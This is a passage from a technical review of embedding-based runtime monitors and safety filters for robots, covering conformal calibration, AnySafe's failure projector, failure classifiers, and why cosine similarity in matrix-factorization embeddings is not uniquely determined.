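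The calculation counts runs rather than frames because neighbouring frames in a run are nearly identical. Forty runs of 100 frames therefore contain far less independent information than 4,000 separate scenes.

The 90 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For any one set, the true rate can be higher or lower, and Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution. With 40 runs and a 10 percent error level, it is Beta(37, 4), with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. There is about a 13 percent chance that the engineer's threshold has a true rate below 85 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 calibration examples, which typically keeps the rate between 88 and 92 percent.

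### The Dubins car

Kapoor and colleagues first tested both thresholds on a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle that only drives forwards and has a limit on how sharply it can turn. They took the environment and the encoder from *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025). The car drives at 1 metre per second and turns by at most 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 metres. The encoder is part of a Dreamer-type world model that Agrawal and colleagues trained on 4,000 randomly steered runs, recorded as 128-by-128-pixel images.

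The monitoring test used 100 runs from a controller with obstacle avoidance, 40 for calibration and 60 for testing. Condition A holds when the car is within 0.25 metres of a goal point at the top right, and condition C holds when it is within 0.5 metres of an obstacle at the bottom right. The monitor used L2 distance with a conformal error level of 10 percent.

| Condition | Precision, best-F1 threshold | Recall, best-F1 threshold | Precision, conformal threshold | Recall, conformal threshold |
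|---|---|---|---|---|
| At goal A | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Near obstacle C | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

With the best-F1 threshold, F1 was 0.85 for A and 0.80 for C. Kapoor and colleagues also list an F1 of 0.85 for the combined condition "at A and not near C", but every figure for this condition repeats the one for A. The two areas don't overlap, so a car at A is never near C.

The agreement rates of 98.6 percent for A and 96.5 percent for C are only a few percentage points higher than those of a monitor that never fires. The precision, recall and agreement figures together imply that A is true in about 5 percent of frames and C in about 7 percent, so such a monitor would agree with the ground truth about 95 percent of the time for A and 93 percent for C.

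The conformal threshold raised recall for the goal from 0.83 to 0.93, as Kapoor and colleagues intended. It also lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79, although they write on their project page that it raised recall "while maintaining precision". The share of detections that were false therefore rose from 13 to 21 percent.

For the obstacle, where a miss could mean a collision, the conformal threshold had slightly lower recall (0.92) than the best-F1 threshold (0.94), which happened to be more cautious. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a minimum for one kind of success but not an improvement over other thresholds.

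Recall in the table is a share of frames, but the theorem concerns the share of runs without a miss, which Kapoor and colleagues do not report. The two can be compared roughly by assuming that all runs spent equal time near C. If at most one run in ten contained a miss, the monitor must have missed about 80 percent of the obstacle frames in those runs to bring overall recall down to 0.92. Otherwise, more than a tenth of the runs contained a miss, which can easily happen with 40 calibration runs.

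For the rule "reach A, then B", where B is a goal at the top left, the monitor had perfect precision, recall and order when scored on whole runs. This test is easier than the frame-level tests because a monitor can recognize A a few frames late and still get the order right.

### Robot arms in simulation

The next tests used simulated robot arms. In the sorting task, the arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours. In the stacking task, it arranges coloured blocks in a target region, and in a task from the MetaWorld benchmark, it picks up an object and places it elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two monitors that also work on embeddings but measure how far an observation is from those in successful runs. PCA-kmeans groups the embeddings from successful runs into clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. logpZO fits a density model to the same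 embeddings.

| F1 by task | ETL, best-F1 threshold | ETL, conformal threshold | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| MetaWorld | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

ETL has the highest average F1 when it uses the best-F1 threshold, as the other two monitors did. It clearly beats both only on stacking. It leads PCA-kmeans by just 0.008 on sorting and scores below logpZO on MetaWorld. With the conformal threshold, its average falls just below logpZO's. A lower F1 is reasonable in exchange for fewer misses, but the claim that ETL outperforms the other monitors applies to the best-F1 threshold, and the claimed guarantee applies to the conformal one.

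ETL also had more information, because an engineer had given it pictures of the event to detect, while the other monitors had only a general model of success. ETL is designed to use such pictures, and the comparison suggests that they help a little. All four monitors did poorly on sorting, where the best F1 was 0.593. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that the relevant changes in this task are more ambiguous in the embedding space.

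### Recordings of real robots

DROID is a large collection of recordings of robot arms working in varied real settings. Kapoor and colleagues chose five tasks with two to four phases each, such as moving a white cloth and then a blue one, and tested whether a monitor could tell which phase the robot was in. ETL reached a mean F1 of 0.813 and had the phases in the right order in four of the five tasks. The researchers compared it with Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. Given a frame and a description of the desired behaviour, Qwen2-VL-2B judged whether the robot had completed the task. Its mean F1 was 0.390, and it had the phases in the right order in two tasks.

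Qwen2-VL-2B dates from 2024 and has only two billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger or newer models. ETL also used thresholds fitted to labeled data, while the language model's answers were converted directly to yes or no. Even so, Qwen2-VL-2B did slightly better than ETL on the four-phase task, with an F1 of 0.585 against 0.531.

In a further DROID test, the monitor had to use a camera on the robot's wrist to detect holding and releasing. Kapoor and colleagues selected 25 recordings that contain a grasp followed by a release, and used 10 for calibration and 15 for evaluation. The ground truth came from the gripper's position sensor. "Hold" was true when the reading was above 0.5, and "release" was true when it was below 0.15 and the gripper had held something earlier.

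The "hold" predicate had a precision of 0.721 and a recall of 0.750. The "release" predicate had a recall of 1.000, but its precision was only 0.162 and its agreement with the ground truth 0.163. One would expect these figures from a monitor that fires on nearly every frame, because it misses nothing and its precision and agreement both equal the share of frames in which the condition is true. A monitor that never fired would have agreed with the ground truth on about 84 percent of frames.

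Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper on its way to an object looks much like an open gripper that has just let go of one. Changing the threshold or the single-frame distance function cannot fix this, because the difference lies in what happened earlier. In ETL, an engineer could define a predicate for "open" instead of "release" and write F(hold ∧ F open), which is true once the gripper has held something and opened afterwards.

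Despite the failure on "release", the monitor got the order of holding and releasing right in all 15 recordings. This is no evidence that it can recognize the order of events, because every recording contained a grasp followed by a release and the correct answer was always "yes". If "release" fires on nearly every frame, the monitor counts the sequence as complete almost as soon as "hold" fires.

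### Missed hazards and false goals

The conformal guarantee limits missed detections, which is the right error to limit for a hazard because a miss may destroy the robot or injure a person, while a false alarm usually causes a needless stop. Luo and colleagues argue that a warning system should have a provable limit on the share of unsafe situations that occur without an alert.

For a goal, a false report of arrival is usually worse than a missed one. After a missed arrival, the robot keeps trying for a while, but after a false report it stops with the task undone, and a robot that learns from such reports learns to repeat the failure. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) compared the two kinds of error in reward signals and found that false positives reduced an agent's final score more than false negatives. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model that judged whether a robot had succeeded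 reported success too often when it answered yes or no. The researchers then counted a run as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and false positives fell markedly on 40 hand-labeled runs.

For Goal A of the Dubins car, the conformal threshold increased the share of false detections, the worse kind of error, by more than half.

The same argument, reversed, can produce a guarantee for goals. For each of 40 calibration runs, the engineer records as a score the smallest distance among the frames in which the robot has not reached the goal, then sets the threshold to the fourth smallest score. A new run's score has a 4/41 chance of falling below this threshold, so with a probability of about 90 percent the run contains no false "reached". Kapoor and colleagues do not test such a threshold, and it could be very strict. The frames just before a car enters the goal area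 probably look almost the same as the first frames inside, so the monitor might report an arrival only when the car was well inside the area, or not at all.

Most rules combine goals and hazards, and the guarantee does not automatically cover the combination. A monitor can wrongly approve a run under "eventually reach A and always avoid C" if it falsely detects A or misses C. Conformal thresholds for both predicates limit missed detections, so they control only the second error. Errors also add up across predicates. With five hazards and an error level of 10 percent for each, the chance of missing a frame of at least one hazard could be as high as 50 percent. Keeping the total at 10 percent requires an error level of 2 percent for each hazard, which takes at least 49 calibration runs per hazard.

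An alternative is to calibrate the result of the time operators instead of the individual frames. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) does this by training a network to predict quantities such as the smallest margin over a whole time window. The error allowance then hardly depends on the length of the window, although the prediction becomes harder.

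### When a planner uses the predicate

Step 3 of the derivation depends on exchangeability. This assumption is reasonable while the controller and surroundings stay the same, because a monitor that only observes the robot does not change its behaviour. The Dubins test satisfied it by design, since the same controller generated both the calibration and test runs.

A planner that uses the predicate to choose its route breaks the assumption, because its search favours plans that the predicate misjudges, as it did among the 1,000 plans that all missed the goal. This can be just as serious for an avoidance rule. Suppose that the shortest routes lead through a fire, and that on 2 percent of them the distance to the fire picture stays above the threshold throughout. A controller that picked one of these routes at random would pass through the fire undetected 2 percent of the time. A planner that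 compares 50 of them, rejects those that the predicate flags and takes the shortest one left would do so about 64 percent of the time, if the errors are independent.

The engineer could recalibrate on runs the planner has produced. But a new threshold changes which routes the planner accepts, so the next runs will again differ from the calibration runs. Agrawal and colleagues use the same kind of calibration for a system that overrides unsafe actions. They state that their guarantee covers only the similarity measure, not the learned function that decides when to override, and they assume that function's errors are small.

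### A poor distance still gets the guarantee

The theorem holds even if the distance is uninformative. Suppose a faulty encoder gives every frame a distance of 1. Every calibration run then has a score of 1, the threshold is 1, and the monitor fires on every frame. It never misses an event, as the theorem guarantees, but it is useless. The monitor for the "release" predicate came close to behaving this way.

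Angelopoulos and Bates likewise note that the guarantee of conformal prediction in general always holds, but its usefulness depends on the score. For example, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* calibrates a quadcopter warning system on 25 unsafe runs, with a score based on the unsafe runs alone, safe runs alone or both. In 500 test runs, all three versions stayed within the guaranteed error rate, but the one using both raised fewer false alarms.

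A good overall rate can also hide a consistent failure. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that is always right about a group making up 90 percent of the population and always wrong about the remaining 10 percent, yet is still right 90 percent of the time. In the same way, if nine fires in ten burn with bright flames and the tenth only smoulders, a fire monitor can satisfy its guarantee and miss every smouldering fire. Calibrating separately for each kind of fire solves this, but the engineer has to know beforehand that the distinction matters and, at a 10 percent error level, needs at least nine runs with smouldering fires.

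Every distance function gets the same guarantee on recall, so a fair comparison would be to calibrate each one to the same error level and compare their precision. Kapoor and colleagues promised such a comparison in their appendix but did not make it. Their results with L2 distance on the Dubins car and cosine distance on DROID don't show which distance is better, because the encoder, robot and tasks also differed. The DROID encoder turns each frame into 3,840 numbers and comes from a video model trained on DROID itself. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it separates the scenes better than general-purpose encoders such as DINOv2. The F1 of 0.813 is therefore evidence for cosine distance on an encoder already trained on this kind of recording, and an engineer who starts with a general-purpose encoder may get a lower score.

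## AnySafe: avoiding a failure shown in a picture

If an encoder does not separate the scenes that a rule needs to distinguish, an engineer can train a new distance on top of it. Agrawal and colleagues did this in September 2025 with AnySafe, a system that takes a picture of a failure from the user and keeps a robot away from similar situations. A person or another program controls the robot, and AnySafe checks each action before the robot takes it. If the action would make the failure inevitable, AnySafe replaces it with a safer one.

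Engineers call such a component a safety filter. Earlier filters for camera-based robots could avoid only the failure they had learned in training. With AnySafe, the user only has to change the picture to specify a different failure. For example, a robot arm that sweeps objects across a table may have to keep them out of one area today and a different area tomorrow.

### The safety value function

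The distance to a failure picture depends only on the robot's current state, and by the time the robot is close to a failure, it may be too late to avoid it. AnySafe builds on *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), which uses a safety value function to predict whether the robot can still avoid the failure. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a robot arm lifts a green block from between two red ones, and the failure is a red block falling over. During one unsafe run, a classifier that judged only the current state detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks were down. The safety value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

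Let ℓ(z) be the margin of the current embedding z, a number that is negative if the robot is already in failure. Let f(z, a) be the embedding that the world model predicts after action a. The safety value is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the margin of the current state.
2. Predict the next state for every possible action, and keep the highest of their values, because the robot can choose its best action.
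3. Take the smaller of these two numbers, because a route is only as safe as its worst moment.

For example, suppose the current margin is 0.6 and the robot has three possible actions, which lead to states with values of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The highest value is 0.3, so V is 0.3. If all three values were negative, V would be negative too, even though the robot had not failed yet.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer starts with a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. For a simple car, whose state is just its position and heading, it can do this on a grid. The embeddings in AnySafe's car experiment have 544 coordinates, far too many for a grid. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate V, together with a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest value. They also used a discounted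 version of the equation,

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

with γ slightly below 1, which guarantees a unique solution.

### Replacing the classifier with a picture

The margin in the work of Nakamura and colleagues is the output of a classifier for one kind of failure. AnySafe computes it from the user's picture instead:

ℓ(z, c) = −cos( P(z), P(c) )

Here c is the embedding of the picture and P is the failure projector, a small network that Agrawal and colleagues trained for this purpose. The margin runs from −1, when the two projected vectors point the same way, to 1, when they point in opposite directions. A state counts as a failure if its margin is at or below a threshold δ, which the team set by conformal calibration.

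Ignoring the discount, V is the negative of the highest similarity to the picture that the robot will reach if it does its best to keep the similarity low. With δ = −0.8, any state with a similarity of at least 0.8 is a failure. The filter allows a proposed action if it leads to a state from which the robot can keep the similarity below 0.7. If the similarity would reach 0.85 after the action whatever the robot did next, the fallback policy takes over.

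A single value function handles all pictures because it takes c as a second input. During training, Agrawal and colleagues drew c at random from the images that the world model had learned from. Training with only nine representative embeddings raised the share of unsafe states that the filter missed from 8 percent to 22 percent.

The user can also change the threshold without retraining. Lowering every margin by the same constant lowers every value by that constant, because the minimum and maximum shift with their inputs. In a simulated car test, the team calibrated the threshold for forbidden circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.377, 0.477 and 0.569 metres, which is outside the circle in each case, but the car still entered the circle in 8 to 12 percent of runs.

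### The failure projector

The projector has two layers and learns from pairs of images with a label s for how similar they should be. In the car experiment, the label depends only on the distance D, in metres, between the car's positions in the two images:

s = max( 1 − D²/√2, −1 )

Two images of the car in the same spot have a label of 1. The label falls to about 0.82 at half a metre and reaches −1 at about 1.7 metres. The car's heading plays no part. For a pair of embeddings z₁ and z₂, the training loss is

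( cos( P(z₁), P(z₂) ) − s )²

This trains the projector to give similar outputs for cars that are close together, even if they point in different directions.

By the formula for unit vectors, if the cosine equals the label, 1 − D²/√2, the squared L2 distance between the rescaled outputs is √2 D², so the L2 distance is about 1.19 D. A projector that matched the label exactly would therefore make embedding distance proportional to physical distance up to 1.7 metres. No projector can do this, because points that preserve all the straight-line distances of a flat area must lie in a plane, whereas unit vectors lie on a sphere, and a plane meets a sphere only in a circle. A projector can still come close enough to be useful.

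### Raw and projected similarity on the Dubins car

Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on the Dubins car with 50 failure pictures. For each picture, the forbidden region was a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres around the car's position shown there. They computed the true safety value on a grid of positions and headings and checked how often the filter's classifications of states as safe or unsafe matched it. A state is unsafe if the car is already inside the circle or cannot avoid entering it.

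AnySafe also tested the fallback policy from 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could avoid the circle. The safe rate is the share of these runs in which the car stayed out of the circle.

| Filter | Failure region | Unsafe states classified as safe | Balanced accuracy | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position and heading | Any | 0.050 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| Raw similarity | Any | 0.480 | 0.755 | 0.836 |
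| Projected similarity (AnySafe) | Any | 0.082 | 0.942 | 0.924 |
| Failure classifier | Centre only | 0.041 | 0.965 | 0.908 |
| Projected similarity, one picture | Centre only | 0.080 | 0.946 | 0.904 |

With the projector, the filter classified 8 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 48 percent for raw similarity. The fallback policy entered the circle in 19 of the 250 runs with projected similarity and 41 with raw similarity. A filter given the car's true position and heading failed in 3.

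The paper labels the third column a false-positive rate without defining "positive", but its other figures show that positive means safe. The precision, recall and false-positive rate imply that about 78 percent of the tested states are positive. The forbidden circle covers about 9 percent of the car's 3-by-3-metre area, and adding the states from which a collision is unavoidable could not raise the unsafe share to 78 percent. When the circle's radius shrinks to 0.3 metres, the positive share grows to about 91 percent, as the share of safe states should.

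AnySafe reports F1 scores of 0.933 for raw similarity and 0.971 for projected similarity. The gap looks small because most states are safe, so even a filter that called every state safe would have an F1 of about 0.88. That filter's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe states, would be only 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the raw embedding space "is not well aligned for detecting failures". It is odd, though, that the filter using raw similarity misses 48 percent of unsafe states. They calibrated AnySafe's threshold to detect 99.5 percent of image pairs in which the cars are within 0.5 metres of each other. If they did the same for raw similarity, a poor distance should have caused false alarms rather than misses. The value function should not have added misses inside the circle either, because V can never be higher than the current margin. Yet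 the car's speed and turning limit imply that only about 30 percent of unsafe states are outside the circle, so the filter must miss at least a quarter of the states inside it.

Either the raw filter had a different kind of threshold, which the paper does not specify, or its learned value function was inaccurate. AnySafe does report that raw similarity led to "poorly learned value functions". The 0.480 is therefore an error rate for the whole filter, and the raw cosine similarity may account for only part of it.

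### Sweeping chocolates with a robot arm

In the second experiment, a real robot arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush. The world model was DINO-WM, the DINOv2-based model from the granule experiment. Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on 300 runs with similarity labels based on where the chocolates were in the image.

The researchers recorded 30 sweeps towards various forbidden areas and replayed them with the filter switched on. With AnySafe, the chocolates came within the threshold distance of the forbidden area less than 2 percent of the time. The researchers also trained three filters with failure classifiers, each for a different area. When the picture showed an area between two of these, AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the other filters did.

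AnySafe reports that, without the projector, similarity between DINOv2 embeddings gave "ineffective value function estimates". It supports this with a graph of the safety value during one replayed run and gives no error rate. The method of comparison also put raw similarity at a disadvantage. The team reduced the patch embeddings to a single vector of 384 numbers by taking the norm of each feature across all patches. Like Chamfer distance, this vector ignores where each patch is, so it is a poor basis for a rule about the positions of objects. A patch-by-patch comparison might have done better.

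The projector took the same 384 numbers as input, plus three for the position and angle of the robot's hand. It could use the traces of position in the patch embeddings and also the hand data, which hints at where the chocolates are because the brush pushes them. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

### Heading: irrelevant to the rule, essential for control

AnySafe uses the projected vectors only to compute the margin. Its value function and fallback policy receive the full embeddings. When Agrawal and colleagues instead gave these two components projected vectors for both the car and the picture, the filter lost the information about the car's heading, and the safe rate fell from 0.924 to 0.504.

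For example, suppose a car is 0.8 metres from the centre of the forbidden circle. It cannot turn sharply enough to avoid the circle if it is pointing at the centre, but it can drive on if it is pointing away. The projector learned to ignore heading, so it gives nearly the same output in both cases, and a value function that takes only this output as input must give them nearly the same value. The fallback policy has a similar problem, because it has no information about whether the circle is on the car's left or right.

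Balanced accuracy fell much less, from 0.942 to 0.899. Most positions are safe or unsafe regardless of heading, so the filter can still classify them correctly. The fallback policy, however, needs the heading when a collision is close but avoidable. An engineer looking only at the classification scores would not have expected it to fail half the time.

The car's heading does not explain all of the results. When the team projected only the failure picture and kept the full embedding of the current state, the safe rate still fell to 0.828. The rule ignores the heading of the car in the picture, so projecting the picture should not have removed anything relevant. The projector may also have discarded some detail about position, or the results may vary between training runs. AnySafe reports only one figure for each version.

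A distance used in a safety rule should ignore everything irrelevant to the rule, but a controller may need some of that information to obey the rule. AnySafe therefore uses one representation to measure similarity and another to choose actions.

### Why the 2026 monitors did well on the same encoder

Kapoor and colleagues used L2 distance between embeddings from the encoder of AnySafe's world model for their Dubins car monitors, which worked well. They do not mention the failure projector, so they probably used the raw embeddings. They write that distances in this space "reflect semantic similarity between observations", which seems to contradict the finding that raw similarity works badly.

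The two results are compatible because the tests differ in several ways. For example, the monitors used L2 distance, while AnySafe's raw comparison used cosine similarity. Only L2 distance reflects any information in the embeddings' lengths, but neither team compared the two distances, so it is unclear whether this contributed to the different results.

The monitors also had an easier task. They only had to detect whether the car was currently close to a place, whereas AnySafe had to determine whether the car could still avoid it. Each monitor had its own threshold, calibrated for one of only three targets, while AnySafe needed a single threshold for 50 pictures. Raw distances could separate near from far around each target and still fail with a single threshold if the right threshold varied between pictures.

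The two tests also covered different states. The monitoring test used runs from a controller that steered around the obstacle, so the car probably approached each place from a limited range of directions. AnySafe's test covered a grid of positions and headings. If the raw embeddings mix position with heading, a car in the right place but pointing the wrong way may have an embedding far from the target's. This would cause many errors on the grid but few on the controller's usual routes.

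A researcher could find out which difference matters most by measuring L2 and cosine distance, with and without the projector, on the same grid of states, using each only to judge whether the car is near the target. For now, the monitoring result supports raw L2 distance for recognizing a few fixed places along familiar routes. The result is weaker evidence for a safety filter, because a filter changes the robot's actions and can take it off those routes.

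### Failure classifiers as an alternative

When the failure is known in advance, an engineer can train a classifier on the embeddings and do without a distance. Nakamura and colleagues trained theirs with the loss

average over safe images of max(0, m − ℓ(z)) + average over failure images of max(0, m + ℓ(z))

where m is a small positive number. A safe image costs nothing once its score is at least m, and a failure image costs nothing once its score is at most −m. The labels are a simple yes or no. To teach a robot arm not to spill sweets from an open bag, the team labeled images from 1,300 runs, including 150 in which the arm spilled some. Writing a formula for such a spill would be very hard, but recognizing one in an image is easy.

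In the Dubins car results for a single failure at the centre, the classifier passed 4.1 percent of unsafe states as safe, and projected similarity to one fixed picture passed 8.0 percent. Their safe rates were almost equal, at 0.908 and 0.904. The classifier is therefore at least as good when the failure never changes. AnySafe's advantage is that a new failure requires only a new picture, whereas a classifier needs new labels and the filter needs a new value function.

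A classifier's score is also a poor measure of how close the failure is. The loss above is zero for any safe image with a score of at least m, however near the failure is. Scores can therefore stay almost constant and then drop suddenly at the boundary. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a problem for filters that adjust an action slightly instead of replacing it. Such a filter compares the safety values of many possible actions, and if the values are nearly equal, it cannot distinguish the riskier actions.

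Their remedy is a gradient penalty. They take a safe embedding and a failure embedding, pick a random point on the straight line between them, and penalize the classifier if its score changes too steeply or too gently there. In a simulated car test, the penalty reduced the largest step-to-step change in the score from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, while F1 rose slightly from 0.981 to 0.991.

AnySafe then tested the filter on a real arm that had to lift the bag of sweets. Without a filter, the arm spilled sweets in 62 percent of the trials. None of the filters allowed a spill, but the arm lifted the bag safely in 80 percent of the trials when the filter used the gradient penalty, compared with 38 percent when it did not. The penalty needs no extra labels and makes the score smoother. The score still has no physical unit, because equal distances between embeddings need not mean equal progress towards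 a spill.

### What pretrained features contain

The projector and the classifier both suggest that an embedding can contain information that its raw distances don't reflect. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) found more evidence of this in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*. They trained classifiers on features from five pretrained vision models, including DINOv2, using failure labels from simulators. On a Dubins car task with two obstacles, the classifier's score closely followed the true distance to the nearest obstacle. The correlation was between 0.958 and 0.974 for three of the models (VC-1, R3M and ResNet-50), even though the team had left the models unchanged.

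However, good classifiers did not lead to good filters. With no filter, the car spent an average of 8.18 steps per run in a failure state. With filters built from four of the five unchanged models, it spent more, averaging 8.44 to 9.80. The difficulty was learning from these features which states lead to a collision. Classifier errors cannot be the cause, because the team trained the value function on true distances, which the simulator supplied here.

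Fine-tuning the vision model while training the value function usually helped. With DINOv2's summary vector, the average fell from 4.96 steps to 0.60. But fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so the existing world model no longer fits them. Fine-tuning can also make a filter too cautious. In another driving task, the success rate with R3M fell from 86 to 32 percent.

### The labels behind each approach

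| Approach | Labels for training | What a new failure requires |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding distance | None, except to set the threshold | A picture |
| Projected similarity | A similarity score for each pair of images | A picture, if the scores cover this kind of failure |
| Failure classifier | "Safe" or "failure" for each image | New labels, a new classifier and a new value function |
| Classifier with gradient penalty | "Safe" or "failure" for each image | The same as for a failure classifier |

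Similarity scores are the hardest labels to obtain. Agrawal and colleagues could compute them because a simulator supplied the car's position and they had the pixel coordinates of the chocolates. They acknowledge that needing such detailed labels is a limitation. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a person can mark an image as a failure much more easily than they can say how close the robot is to failing.

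The labels also restrict which failures a picture can specify. AnySafe's projector for the robot arm learned to compare the positions of chocolates, so from a picture of melted chocolate the filter would probably detect the chocolate's position but not that it had melted. The user can choose which position to avoid, but the engineer has already chosen position as the basis for comparison. A projector for fires would need labels for how similar two fires are in the danger they pose, which no position sensor can supply. AnySafe also assumes that the failure picture resembles images from the world model's training data.

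When the labels are positions, an engineer could instead train a network to estimate the position and write the rule in metres. Agrawal and colleagues did not test this more direct approach. The projector is more useful when people can judge how similar two scenes are but cannot name the quantities that make them similar.

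## Matrix factorization: when training does not determine the distance

AnySafe needed a trained projector because raw similarity between embeddings worked poorly for its safety rule. Raw distances can also fail for the more basic reason that training may not determine them. Two sets of embeddings can give exactly the same predictions but different distances. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for matrix factorization, a method that recommender systems use to learn embeddings of users and items.

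### One model, two penalties

The data are a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. An entry might be 1 if the user has watched the film and 0 otherwise. The model learns two matrices, A and B, each with a row of k numbers for every film. A film's row in B is its embedding. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the films the user has watched, so the rows of XA are the user embeddings. The predicted score of a film for a user is the dot product of their embeddings, and XABᵀ contains all the predictions.

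Training brings the predictions close to X. It also adds a penalty on large numbers, with a weight λ, to keep the model from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues compare two common versions, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries:

Product penalty: minimize ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Separate penalties: minimize ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ( ‖XA‖² + ‖B‖² )

The version with separate penalties is ordinary matrix factorization and resembles weight decay, which penalizes large weights in deep networks. The product penalty has the same effect as randomly deleting inputs during training. In earlier experiments, models trained with the product penalty predicted unseen data better, which gives engineers a good reason to choose it.

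### Rescaling the coordinates

Choose a positive number dₖ for each coordinate, multiply column k of A by dₖ and divide column k of B by dₖ. If D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, the new matrices are AD and BD⁻¹, and their product is

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

The objective with the product penalty contains A and B only through ABᵀ, so its value stays the same. Training has no reason to prefer one choice of D over another. The cosine similarity between items i and j, however, becomes

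cos(i, j) = Σₖ bᵢₖ bⱼₖ / dₖ² ÷ √( Σₖ bᵢₖ² / dₖ² · Σₖ bⱼₖ² / dₖ² )

which depends on D. For example, take two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user at (2, 1). The table shows what happens when the item coordinates are stretched or shrunk and the user coordinates change inversely.

| Factors for the item coordinates | Items | User | Predicted scores | Cosine | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
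| 1 and 1 | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 and 0.5 | (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) | (1, 2) | 3 and 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 2 | (0.5, 2), (0.5, −2) | (4, 0.5) | 3 and 1 | −0.88 | 4 |

Suppose an embedding predicate defines two items as similar if their L2 distance is at most 1.5. The predicate is false in the top row, true in the middle row and false in the bottom row. With factors of s and 1/s, the cosine is (s⁴ − 1)/(s⁴ + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1, and the distance is 2/s. Rescaling the embeddings to unit length after training does not change these cosines.

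Stark (2015) had made a more general version of this argument in *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems*. Without a penalty, the training loss stays the same if any invertible matrix transforms the item embeddings and its inverse transpose transforms the user embeddings. Rotations preserve L2 distance and cosine similarity, but most invertible matrices change both.

### Every item similar only to itself

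The most striking case in Steck and colleagues' paper is the full-rank model, in which the embeddings have as many coordinates as there are items. The solution then has the form

ABᵀ = V S Vᵀ

V comes from the singular value decomposition of X, and its rows are perpendicular and have length 1. S is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²), where σᵢ are the singular values of X. The engineer can split this product in different ways. If A = VS and B = V, the item embeddings are the rows of V, so any two different items have cosine similarity 0 and L2 distance √2, even if exactly the same people watch them. If instead A = V and B = VS, the cosine similarities are generally not zero.

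With two items, for instance, V could have the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and S could have the entries 0.9 and 0.5. The cosine between the two items is then 0 with B = V and 0.53 with B = VS. For a user who has watched only one of the items, both models predict a score of 0.7 for that item and 0.2 for the other.

The split B = V is useless for finding similar items but works well for recommending them. Because all item embeddings have length 1, ranking the items for a user by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by predicted score. Good recommendations are therefore not evidence that the distances between items are meaningful.

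### What separate penalties settle

Separate penalties remove the freedom to rescale. Suppose the example has a second user at (2, −1). The squared entries of all user and item embeddings then add up to 14 in the top row of the table, 18.5 in the middle row and 41 in the bottom row. The smallest possible total with the same predictions is 12, which occurs when the items are at (1.41, 1) and (1.41, −1) and the cosine between them is 0.33. Training with separate penalties would produce this scaling.

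The result is unique up to rotation, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether it gives the best measure of similarity. Stark points out that two penalties can each give a unique result but different distances. In the example, weighting the user penalty sixteen times as heavily as the item penalty would double the distance between the items from 2 to 4, even though the items and predictions would be the same.

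### The simulation and the remedies

Steck and colleagues lacked a good measure of semantic similarity for real data, so they simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Users chose items based on their cluster preferences and each item's popularity. The team trained embeddings with 50 coordinates and drew heatmaps of the cosine similarities between all items. Three choices of D under the product penalty gave very different heatmaps, and separate penalties gave a fourth. The team avoided extreme scalings, although these would have made the differences larger.

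The heatmaps show that reasonable choices of D can lead to different conclusions about which items are alike, but not how often this happens in practice, because the team picked the three scalings itself. A real training run ends at one scaling, which depends on its starting point and optimizer. The paper does not measure how much repeated runs differ or score how well each version recovered the clusters.

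The paper suggests training the model on cosine similarity if the engineer will use it later. It also suggests normalizing before or during training, for example by standardizing the columns of X or correcting for the popularity of items. Normalizing may improve the similarities, but standardizing X does not make them unique under the product penalty, because the objective still depends only on ABᵀ.

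The paper also suggests comparing predictions instead of embeddings. In the example with two users, one item has predicted scores of 3 and 1, and the other has 1 and 3. The cosine between these lists is 0.6 and their L2 distance is about 2.83. Both numbers are the same for every D because the predictions are, but they depend on which users the engineer includes.

### From matrices to deep networks

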